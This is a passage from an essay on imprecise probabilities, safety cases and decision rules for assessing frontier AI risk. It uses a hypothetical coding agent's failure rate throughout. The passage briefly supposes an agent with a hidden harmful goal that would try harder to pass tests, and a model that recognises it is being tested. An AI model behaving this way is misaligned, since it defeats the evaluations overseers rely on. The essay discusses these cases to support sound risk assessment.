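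Some risks receive no estimate. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in the system card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1. Readers can easily mistake a missing estimate for a low one. Assessments by one outside body across several companies might expose such gaps. METR piloted this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

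### Bands and simulated ranges

Researchers outside the large developers have been more willing to use numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, assign the harm's likelihood and severity to bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

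A band is easier to interpret than a word because its limits are fixed, and an assessor can choose one without claiming to know an exact probability. But bands become very wide when assessors combine them. Suppose an accident requires three steps, and each has a probability between 1% and 10% given the steps before it. The accident then has a probability between 0.0001% and 0.1%, a thousandfold range. Fixed limits can also separate similar estimates and group very different ones. If there is a limit at 10%, estimates of 9% and 11% fall in different bands, while 11% and 90% might share one. When prior expectations and tests point to different bands, the assessor should report both, since a band in the middle may have no support from either.

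SaferAI, a French nonprofit, builds more detailed models. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimate these quantities for AI systems with given scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, so a better score can directly change the risk estimate.

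SaferAI's method links the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. A computer draws a value for every uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times to produce a simulated range. SaferAI acknowledges that its estimates are very uncertain but argues that publishing them lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

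A simulated range depends heavily on whether the model treats errors in different estimates as independent. Suppose yearly harm is the product of four quantities, and experts are 90% sure that each of their estimates is within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the estimated harm is within a factor of nine of the truth. If all four estimates are instead too high or too low by the same factor, the 90% range widens to a factor of 81.

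Experts who generally overrate AI may well err in the same direction. Assessors could build a credal set from several assumptions about how these errors are related, and report a simulated range for each. They also need a range for the link between benchmark scores and real attacks. Models that did very well on a written virology test gave novices little clear help in a laboratory. A model that solves hacking exercises may likewise help real attackers less than its score suggests, though it could also help them more.

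The biosecurity forecasts described earlier are even simpler, since each respondent gave a point estimate. The spread of these estimates shows how much respondents disagree, but not how unsure each one is.

### What the EU Code of Practice accepts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The estimate may be qualitative or quantitative, in formats that include a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A single word such as "moderate" can be enough, as can a table that pairs a range of probabilities with a range of financial damage.

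The Code therefore permits imprecise probabilities without requiring them. It does require companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and this margin must account for uncertainty, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Anthropic's correction of its February grade, for example, could inform such a margin. But it is hard to add a margin to "very low" because nobody can say how far it is from "low".

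### How confident must each part of a safety case be?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) study how to express confidence in such an argument. Their example is a safety case for the claim that an AI model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They find that confidence is difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so can reveal weaknesses in the argument.

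Their calculation shows how demanding a long argument is. Suppose the conclusion depends on seven parts, all of which must hold. If the parts are independent, the confidence that all seven hold is the product of the seven separate figures. For 95% confidence overall, each part needs

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

Assessors can rarely tell whether their confidence in a part should be 98% or 99.3%, so a range, such as 95% to 99%, is more realistic. If all seven parts have this range and are independent, overall confidence lies between 0.95^7 and 0.99^7, or about 70% to 93%.

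The assessor may also not know whether the parts are independent. Two of them might depend on the same test, or on the same assumption that the model did not recognise that test. Without any assumption about dependence, the lowest possible confidence comes from adding up the chances that each part fails:

lower limit = 1 − 7 × 5% = 65%

This happens if no two parts ever fail together, because each failure then ruins the argument on a separate occasion. The highest possible confidence is 99%, which requires that each part deserves 99% confidence and that all seven fail on the same occasions.

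| Confidence in each part | Overall, if the parts are independent | Overall, with no assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% in all seven | 70% | 65% to 95% |
| 99% in all seven | 93% | 93% to 99% |
| Between 95% and 99% in all seven | 70% to 93% | 65% to 99% |
| 99% in six, 90% in one | 85% | 84% to 90% |

Assuming that the parts are independent is only slightly optimistic in this kind of argument, because without that assumption the bottom of the range falls from 70% to 65%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the whole argument, however the parts depend on each other, needs confidence of 1 − 5%/7 in each part, which also rounds to 99.3%. Most of the range's width below 93% comes from not knowing whether the parts deserve 95% or 99% confidence.

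By contrast, when any one of several safeguards would be enough to prevent harm, a shared weakness can greatly increase the risk. Suppose three safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.0125%. If the safeguards share a weakness, it could be as high as 5%, which is 400 times as high. An assessor should therefore look hardest for shared weaknesses where the safety case relies on backups. Anthropic's four reasons for doubting hidden misalignment work like backups, since each supports the same conclusion, so an error they have in common could seriously weaken that conclusion.

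The last row of the table shows the effect of one weak part. Assuming independence, raising the six strong parts from 99% to 99.9% would increase overall confidence only from 85% to 89%, while raising the weak part from 90% to 99% would increase it to 93%. If a developer publishes only the overall figure, readers can't tell which part most needs work.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so 65% confidence in the argument does not imply a 35% chance that the system is unsafe. If all seven parts together would prove the claim, and nothing is known about whether the claim holds when a part fails, the probability that it is true lies between 65% and 100%. These bounds resemble the belief and plausibility described in the previous section. Finding a flaw in the argument reduces only the lower bound, so an assessor needs direct evidence of danger, such as a failed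 test, to reduce the upper bound.

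## Is a single probability better than a range?

An assessor could replace any of these ranges with a single number by choosing one prior and trusting it. Many Bayesians think a rational person should do that, even when the evidence is thin or conflicting. They argue that people who use ranges make bad decisions, have trouble learning from evidence, and are hard to hold to account for their forecasts.

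### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He imagines offering two bets, one right after the other, to someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is a range from 10% to 80%.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
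| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will not change their mind about the weather between the bets. Refusing both is therefore a mistake, because accepting both earns $5 whatever happens.

Nobody with a single probability would make this mistake, because Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, so at least one is worth taking whatever the probability. With a range of 10% to 80%, Bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Neither bet is clearly good or bad, and several well-known rules for acting on ranges, including Levi's and Walley's, allow the person to refuse both.

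A company unsure whether its new model is dangerous could make the same mistake. It might decide not to release the model because it could be dangerous, then decide not to buy a safeguard because the model could be safe. If the payoffs followed the pattern in the table, releasing the model with the safeguard would have been profitable whether or not the model was dangerous.

Elga considers several ways to repair the rules and rejects them all. The person could bet as if the probability of rain were 45%, the middle of the range, and so pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. But if the evidence cannot justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, which would lead them to accept Bet B. But by the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make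 people more confident that it will rain. Or the person could refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that refusing Bet A does not change what the person could win or lose on Bet B, so it should not affect whether they accept Bet B.

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, because he thought the person need not use the same probability distribution for both decisions. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* objects that Elga calculates the value of Bet A as if nothing came after it, although the person knows that Bet B is next.

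A cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value would refuse Bet A on its own, but will accept it if they look ahead to Bet B. They can foresee that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, whose expected value could be −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If they accept Bet A, they will accept Bet B too, because it turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not refute this rule, but notes that the rule sometimes leads people to pay to avoid information.

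Elga's bets are a good reason to consider related decisions together, but a weaker reason to stop using ranges to describe beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can make a range of probabilities wider, as in Walley's example of two coin tosses. Statisticians call this dilation, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied when it occurs in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). The philosopher Roger White later used dilation to argue against imprecise probabilities, with the following puzzle.

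Ann knows whether a claim is true, and Ben has no idea. Ann paints over both sides of a fair coin so that Ben cannot tell which is heads. She writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

Before seeing the result, Ben gave heads a probability of exactly one half. Now he knows that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so his probability of heads must equal his probability of the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed facing up, the coin would have landed heads only if the claim was false, and the range would again have been 0 to 1. So Ben could predict before looking that his probability of heads would change from one half to this range whatever he saw. White thought this showed the theory was defective. If Ben knows that his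 range will soon be 0 to 1, it seems that it should be 0 to 1 already.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that each member of Ben's credal set updates sensibly. A member that gives the claim a 90% chance moves to 90% for heads if the claim is facing up and to 10% if the denial is. These average 50%, which was that member's initial probability for heads. Ben also ends up with a different credal set depending on which side he sees, even though both sets give the same range for heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the puzzle is therefore partly a warning against treating a range as a complete description of someone's beliefs.

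Dilation can also reveal a real disagreement. Suppose two experts both assign a 10% chance that the coding agent has a hidden harmful goal, and the company tests the agent. The first expert thinks a harmless agent would pass 80% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time. The second thinks a harmful agent would take more care to pass, and puts the figures at 40% for a harmless agent and 80% for a harmful one.

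| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After a pass | 5% | 18% |
| After a fail | 25% | 4% |

The range widens whether the agent passes or fails. This seems reasonable, because the experts never agreed about what the test would show, and their shared estimate of 10% had hidden the disagreement.

Dilation causes problems when people act on the wider range. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose Ben can win $15 if the painted coin landed heads and lose $10 if it landed tails. Before he looks, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. Afterwards its lowest expected value is −$10, so he must refuse it under the cautious rule. Ben would therefore pay up to $2.50 to decide before looking.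 A company that followed this rule could have a reason to avoid a free safety test, which is a serious objection to using the rule for safety decisions.

Other ways of updating have their own problems. *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) uses the example of a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler about whom we know nothing. We learn that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the probability of heads dilates from one half to the whole range between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule keeps it at one half, but also sets the probability that the boxer won at exactly one half, although we still know nothing about either fighter.

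### Priors that never learn

A range that starts too wide may never narrow, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose a credal set contains every possible probability that the coding agent has a hidden harmful goal, and the company gets a test result that is 1,000 times more likely if the agent has such a goal than if it doesn't. The result raises a starting probability of one in a million to about one in a thousand, but it raises one in a billion only to about one in a million. However strong the evidence is, some starting probabilities are too low for it to raise them much, so the range is still 0 to 100%.

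Martin proves a general version of this result. If a claim's probability starts as a range of 0 to 100%, no observation with a lower probability above zero can narrow that range under the generalised Bayes rule. Defenders of single probabilities can fairly say that someone who starts with this range to avoid making assumptions will not learn anything about the claim from such observations.

Walley's model for the bag of marbles, which allows any prior guess but fixes the strength at 2, avoids the problem. After s failures in n tasks, the probability of failure on the next task runs from

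s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2)

With no failures in 1,000 tasks, the range narrows from 0% to 100% down to 0% to 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. Martin's result does not apply, because a clean record is almost impossible under the priors with guesses close to 100%. When one occurs anyway, those priors carry the weight of only two imaginary failures against 1,000 real successes.

The price is an assumption about strength that the tests cannot justify.

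| Prior strength | Range after 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 0.1% |
| 2 | 0% to 0.2% |
| 10 | 0% to 1.0% |
| 100 | 0% to 9.1% |

A set of priors with a fixed strength also represents less ignorance than it appears to. With a strength of 2, every prior in the set gives at most a one-in-three chance that exactly one of the first two tasks will fail. Someone who knew nothing could not exclude a failure rate of 50%, which would make that chance one in two. Statisticians therefore call such sets near-ignorance priors.

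Walley did not see inertia as a problem. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state that called for a trivial model, and that priors close to ignorance could still lead to useful conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another proposal, which is to change the updating rule so that it removes priors that gave the data an extremely low probability. After 1,000 clean tasks, the rule would remove the most pessimistic expert's prior. But someone would have to choose the cut-off, and if the tests were unsound, the rule could remove the best prior.

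A single prior requires the same kind of assumption about strength as Walley's set, and it also requires choosing one guess. The flat prior, which many people use to express ignorance about a failure rate, is the member of Walley's set with a guess of 50%. It has the same strength as the rest of the set, 2, and gives a failure probability of 0.1% after 1,000 clean tasks.

### Can anyone score a range?

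Single probabilities make it easy to check a forecaster's record. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 20% receives a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects an average penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and a higher one for reporting any other number, such as 0.17 for 10%. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gives the lowest expected penalty. Over many forecasts, readers can also check calibration, meaning whether about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happened.

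A forecast of "10% to 30%" is much harder to score than a single probability. A scoring rule that uses only the midpoint gives 0% to 40% the same score as 19% to 21%. If the rule uses whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome, the best forecast is 0% to 100%, which never receives a penalty. If it uses whichever end is further away, the forecaster always does at least as well by naming a single number inside the range.

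In 2012 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single numerical score can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. To see why, suppose a rule uses the Brier score for single numbers and gives the range of 10% to 30% a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens, the same as for a forecast of 20%. If the range's penalty when the event does not happen is 0.04 or more, a forecaster who believes the range does at least as well by saying 20%. If that penalty is below 0.04, a forecaster who believes 20% does better by reporting the range. Either way, the rule fails to reward one of them for honesty. Changing the range's penalty would not help, because under a continuous rule some single-number forecast would still receive the same penalty as the range if the event happens.

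In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of this theorem to argue that two views held by the philosopher James Joyce are incompatible: that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that some rational beliefs are imprecise. They also propose a weaker requirement than strict propriety, which a scoring rule for ranges can satisfy.

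Later work has tried to get around the theorem by considering how readers will use a forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, develop scoring rules and a notion of calibration for ranges. They show that a forecaster may need to give a range when nobody knows in advance which errors will do the most harm. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), decision-makers first tell the forecaster how they might turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging its members or by preparing for the worst. The scoring rule then picks one of these methods at random. A forecaster who knew that only the worst case would count could ignore the rest of the range, but random selection prevents this and makes truthful reporting possible.

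A simpler option is to publish the priors behind a range and score each one separately. Each prior for the coding agent's failure rate implies a prediction of how many failures the next test will find, so readers can see which priors predicted well. These scores do not show whether the set as a whole was too wide or too narrow, but they make it harder for an assessor to avoid scrutiny by giving a vague range.

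The case for single numbers is strongest when the outcome will be known soon. Forecasters gave exact percentages when they predicted the results of the wet-lab trial, so readers can tell that the virologists were furthest from the truth. A forecast of "5% to 50%" would have been hard to fault. Forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, whether single numbers or ranges, can't be scored for decades.

### Why 80% and not 80.001%?

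Advocates of ranges often complain that single probabilities are arbitrary. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the same complaint applies to ranges. If no evidence can justify a probability of exactly 44%, it is unclear how evidence could justify a range of exactly 20% to 80% instead of 20% to 80.001%.

An advocate of ranges could defend the choice of end points by saying that several ranges are reasonable, but Carr points out that the same can be said of single probabilities. Using 0 to 100% whenever the true chances are unknown would avoid arbitrary end points, but it would make almost every range useless. The most promising answer is to give more weight to probabilities near the middle of the range. But a weighted set of probabilities is hard to distinguish from an ordinary probability distribution. Carr concludes that a person can have one exact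 probability while being unsure whether it is the one the evidence supports.

Walley admitted that choosing a range's end points would take judgements as precise as choosing a single probability if the end points were meant to describe a person's beliefs completely. He usually treated them as only a partial description, which lets an assessor safely round the range outwards. Changing 0.37%–0.67% to 0.3%–0.7% makes the report less informative but adds no new claim, whereas changing a single estimate from 0.4% to 0.5% replaces one claim with another. Arbitrary end points are therefore less harmful than an arbitrary single estimate, unless a decision depends on exactly where the range ends.

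A full probability distribution over failure rates is a stronger alternative to a range. Suppose two assessors both estimate a failure rate of 0.5%, one with a prior strength of 20 and the other with a strength of 10,000. They assign the same probability to failure on the next task, but one failure in ten new tasks would raise the first assessor's estimate to 3.7% and the second's only to 0.51%. The distributions show how much evidence supports each estimate, which advocates of ranges often say single probabilities cannot do. They also show which failure rates are more plausible than others, whereas a credal range shows only its two ends.

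But the assessor has to justify the distribution's shape. Suppose the experts say only that the failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%. Spreading probability evenly over this range gives an 11% chance that the rate is below 0.2%. The experts could have expressed the same opinion by saying that the agent fails once in every 100 to 1,000 tasks on average. Spreading probability evenly over those numbers of tasks raises the chance to 56%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in climate science, where a flat distribution for how fast ice falls through a cloud implies an uneven one for how long it stays there.

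The choice of distribution shape matters even more when an assessor combines several uncertain quantities. Suppose an accident requires two independent failures, each with an unknown rate between 0% and 10%. The accident rate could be as high as 1%. If the assessor gives each failure rate a flat distribution and treats the two rates as unrelated, the chance that the accident rate exceeds 0.8% is only about 2%. The flat distributions and the assumption that the rates are unrelated make such high accident rates look unlikely, although the experts never said they were.

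An assessor who cannot choose between two distributions can report the results of both. For the experts who said between 0.1% and 1%, the chance that the failure rate is below 0.2% then ranges from 11% to 56%. These endpoints are much easier to defend than the 20% and 80% in Carr's example, because each comes from a prior that someone could reasonably hold.

### What to believe and what to report

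Elga and Carr ask what a perfectly rational person should believe. A safety assessor also has to decide what to tell other people, who may have different priors and stakes. An assessor who accepts Elga's conclusion can still publish a range to show how the answer changes for readers with other reasonable priors, and one who thinks the evidence justifies no single probability can still give one when a forecasting competition requires it. As the philosopher Mark Kaplan observed, a person who names 0.8 only because they have to name a number may have no reason to prefer it to other values.

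Some of the problems affect published ranges too. If a report's set of priors is too broad, no test will narrow the range, and a company that acts on the report one decision at a time may miss a guaranteed gain. But scoring gives assessors a good reason to publish single-number forecasts of results that will arrive soon, whatever they think about rational belief.

For the coding agent with five failures in 1,000 tasks, the assessor could report a personal estimate of 0.4% alongside the range of 0.37% to 0.67% from the other experts' priors. Over the next 10,000 tasks, the personal estimate implies about 40 failures, and the range implies 37 to 67. If 65 tasks then failed, readers would know that the more pessimistic experts had been closer than the assessor.

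## How should decision-makers act on a wide range?

Updating worried experts' priors on 1,000 tasks without a failure gave a probability between 0.1% and 3.3% that the coding agent fails on its next task. Suppose the company must choose between full release, a restricted release and holding the agent back. Under full release, each task brings in 1 unit and each serious unauthorised action costs 100 units. Under restricted release, the agent cannot reach the most valuable systems, so each task brings in 0.6 units and each failure costs 25.

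| Option | Expected value per task | If p is 0.1% | If p is 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 − 100p | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Restricted release | 0.6 − 25p | 0.575 | −0.225 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best if p is below 0.53%, restricted release if p is between 0.53% and 2.4%, and holding back if p is higher. The experts' range includes values of p in all three intervals.

### Ruling options out

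An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set. All three options meet this test, so the rule, which Levi advocated, does not eliminate any of them. Some critics call this paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that sets of probabilities are meant to show when the evidence does not rank the options. It also notes that this deadlock differs from a tie, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie. If the company found a way to make full release worth 0.01 more per task, all three options would still be E-admissible.

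Walley preferred maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option beats it under every prior. Suppose the company could also run a supervised trial worth 0.3 − 15p per task. Restricted release beats the trial whenever p is below 3%, and holding back beats it whenever p is above 2%, so the trial is never the best choice. The trial is still maximal, because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. This seems too lenient, since the company could give a restricted agent half the tasks and hold it back from the rest. That would earn 0.3 − 12.5p per task on average, more than the trial at any failure rate above zero. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a similar argument in favour of E-admissibility, which never keeps an option that such a mixture beats under every prior.

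A quicker method, interval dominance, rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. This can keep an option that is worse than another at every failure rate. For example, full release with a useless fee of 0.05 added per task has a range from −2.35 to 0.85, and interval dominance keeps it because that range overlaps the one for ordinary full release. People who compare published ranges side by side can easily make the same mistake, because the ranges do not show that both options depend on the same p.

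E-admissibility can also reject a sensible compromise. Troffaes imagines bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the lowest expected value of any other option over that range, so a cautious person might want it. But it is not E-admissible, because for every probability in the range, some other option has a higher expected value.

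### Rules that choose one option

Other rules always give an answer, apart from ties, but they give different answers here.

| Rule | What it compares | Choice for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Lowest expected values | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Greatest possible shortfalls from the best option | Restricted release |
| Hurwicz | Weighted averages of lowest and highest expected values | Any of the three, depending on the weight |
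| Midpoint | Expected values at p = 1.7% | Restricted release |

Gamma-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. The lowest values are −2.3, −0.225 and 0, so the company holds the agent back. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, describe the rule as arguably too cautious because it considers only the worst case. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.1% to one in a million would not change the choice, but lowering the top from 3.3% to 2.3% would change it to restricted release. The decision therefore depends entirely on the most pessimistic prior, which predicted the clean test record very poorly.

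Gamma-maximin also favours whatever the company treats as the safe default. If customers are waiting for urgent software repairs, delay causes losses too. Once those losses exceed 0.225 units per task, the rule leads to restricted release.

An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice the company could have made had it known p. The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If p is 0.1%, the regrets are 0 for full release, 0.325 for restricted release and 0.9 for holding back. If p is 3.3%, they are 2.3, 0.225 and 0. The company therefore chooses restricted release, whose largest regret is 0.325, compared with 0.9 for holding back and 2.3 for full release. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends this approach for medical and other policy decisions because a decision-maker can use it without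 first deciding which hypothesis is true.

However, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the company could instead build a tool that reverses unauthorised actions, worth 30p − 0.2 per task because it sells better the more often agents fail. At a failure rate of 3.3%, the tool would earn 0.79, which raises the greatest regret of restricted release to about 1.02. The tool's own greatest regret is 1.07, and that of holding back is still 0.9. Holding back now has the lowest greatest regret, so the company would hold the agent back, even though the only change is the addition of a tool it does not intend to build.

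The Hurwicz rule gives a weight of α to each option's lowest expected value and 1 − α to its highest. Full release scores 0.9 − 3.2α, restricted release scores 0.575 − 0.8α, and holding the agent back scores 0. The company therefore releases the agent fully if α is below 0.14, restricts it if α is between 0.14 and 0.72, and holds it back if α is higher. The evidence does not determine α, so two people with identical beliefs can defend opposite decisions. In this example, all three options do worst at the same end of the range, so choosing α is equivalent to choosing a single failure rate. An α of 0.5 gives the midpoint of the range, a failure rate of 1.7%, at which restricted release earns 0.175 and full release loses 0.7.

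The midpoint of a range depends on the units, as a flat distribution does, so it isn't a neutral choice. If the range is expressed as one failure in every 30 to 1,000 tasks, the midpoint is one in 515, or 0.19%, and full release is the best option at that rate.

The choice of set can matter as much as the choice of rule. *Certified Decisions* (2025) studies people who choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss over a confidence set, which depends only on the data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a related method that selects the policy with the best guaranteed result at a stated level of confidence. After 1,000 clean tasks, the 95% confidence limit on p is about 0.3%, so full release earns at least 0.7 per task and is the cautious choice. Under Gamma-maximin, the experts' set led to the opposite choice. The guarantee for release holds only if the tests represent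 real use, and the experts may have been worried because they doubted that the tests did.

### A safety limit inside the range

Suppose a regulator forbids full release of any agent with a failure rate p of 1% or more, the point at which full release stops being worthwhile in the example. The range for p runs from 0.1% to 3.3%, so the evidence can't establish whether p is below 1%. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The agent is banned if the developer must show that p is below 1%, but released if the regulator must show that p is at least 1%.

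Either side could try to settle the matter with more tests. The developer needs 3,500 further clean tasks to bring the upper end down to 1%, plus 100 more for each failure. If the true rate is 0.1%, it should expect to need about 3,900 tasks, with four failures. If the true rate is 3%, the regulator could prove its case much sooner, because 15 failures in 500 further tasks would raise the lower end to about 1.03%. But customers would be using a dangerous agent in the meantime, and the regulator might not have the access to run the tests.

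Scientific conventions also place a burden of proof, though less openly. After a medical trial, doctors usually keep the existing treatment unless the data reject the hypothesis that the new one is no different. Manski notes that researchers customarily accept a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting this hypothesis and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real difference, and that the theory of testing gives no reason for these figures. The convention also ignores the size of the losses. Full release of the agent would lose 0.1 units per task at a failure rate of 1.1% and 2.3 units at 3.3%, but a 1% limit treats both as the same violation. A rule that allowed only full release or a ban would also exclude restricted release, which has positive value at failure rates up to 2.4%.

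It seems fair to place the burden of proof on developers when a failure could harm people who did not agree to the risk. Developers also know the most about their models and can test them most cheaply. But a regulator should say what evidence would be enough, because no developer can rule out every imaginable failure.

Regulators also have to decide which number to compare with the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally compares mean estimates of accident frequency with its guidelines, but for some analyses of emergency cooling it expects a 95% probability that the reactor stays within its limits. The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose someone gives the most optimistic posterior for the coding agent 80% of the weight and the most pessimistic 20%. The mean failure rate is then 0.74%, which is under the limit, but the 95th percentile is about 3.6%, which is over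 it. Both calculations require weights on the two posteriors, and the experts' disagreement leaves those weights unsettled.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them. Its authors give probability words fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Anthropic's grades, such as "very low", aren't tied to probabilities in this way. IPCC authors can also add one of five levels of confidence, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In one finding, they express high confidence that doubling carbon dioxide is extremely unlikely to warm the planet by less than 1°C in the long run.

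Authors can often choose between a narrow range with low confidence and a wide range with high confidence. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends a proposal to make such statements more consistent and more useful for decisions. But people may not respond to them as intended. In an experiment in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), low expert confidence made participants less decisive but not consistently more careful. They became more likely to take a precaution when the forecast risk was just below the level that justified it, and less likely when the risk was just above that level.

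### Higher stakes and wider sets

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs before anyone relies on it. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) gives the example of two patients who each have a two-thirds probability of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's contradict each other. A standard Bayesian must recommend the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more careful with the second.

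Hill replaces the single credal set with several nested sets. A small set contains only the most credible priors and supports precise conclusions with little confidence, while a larger set supports fewer conclusions with more confidence. The decision-maker judges the stakes, picks the corresponding set and applies a rule such as Gamma-maximin to it. The table shows how this could work for the coding agent.

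| Confidence required | Priors in the set | Range for p | Gamma-maximin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Those that predicted the clean tests reasonably well | 0.1% to 0.4% | Full release |
| Medium | All with guesses from 2% to 6% | 0.1% to 2.0% | Restricted release |
| High | All with guesses from 2% to 10% | 0.1% to 3.3% | Hold back |

The company might accept low confidence when giving the agent to five of its own developers whose work has good backups, but demand high confidence before giving it to thousands of customers. It would apply an equally cautious rule in both cases, but to different beliefs.

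The smallest set in the table excludes every prior that gave the clean test results less than 1% of the probability that the best prior gave them. This removes most of the priors, and the remaining set supports release rather than holding back. In *On Generalized Empirical Bayes Updating*, Augustin (2019) proposes varying the cut-off to build nested sets for the kind of decisions Hill describes. This approach is safe only if the tests were sound.

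An advantage of Hill's approach is that it separates beliefs from caution. Experts can say which priors belong in each set, while elected officials or company directors decide how much confidence a decision requires. Under ordinary Gamma-maximin, one person may report a wider set than another because they know less or because they are more cautious, and readers cannot tell which.

However, a developer could manipulate this approach by dividing a release to 100,000 customers into 1,000 releases to 100 customers each and claiming that the stakes are low every time. The total harm would be the same, so the decision-maker has to judge the stakes for the whole programme.

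Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with plans rather than probabilities. Analysts simulate a plan under many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to do acceptably well in more of them. Restricted release of the agent fails if p exceeds 2.4%, but it never loses more than 0.225 units per task within the experts' range. The company could therefore begin with restricted release, monitor a random sample of tasks, and withdraw the agent if the observed rate approaches 2.4%. This approach is sensible when the company can reverse its decision and would notice failures quickly. It is less suitable for harms such as a stolen password, or for a model whose weights anyone can download. The results also depend on which futures the analysts simulate and what they consider acceptable. If they judge a plan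 by the share of futures in which it succeeds, they implicitly assume that each future is equally likely.

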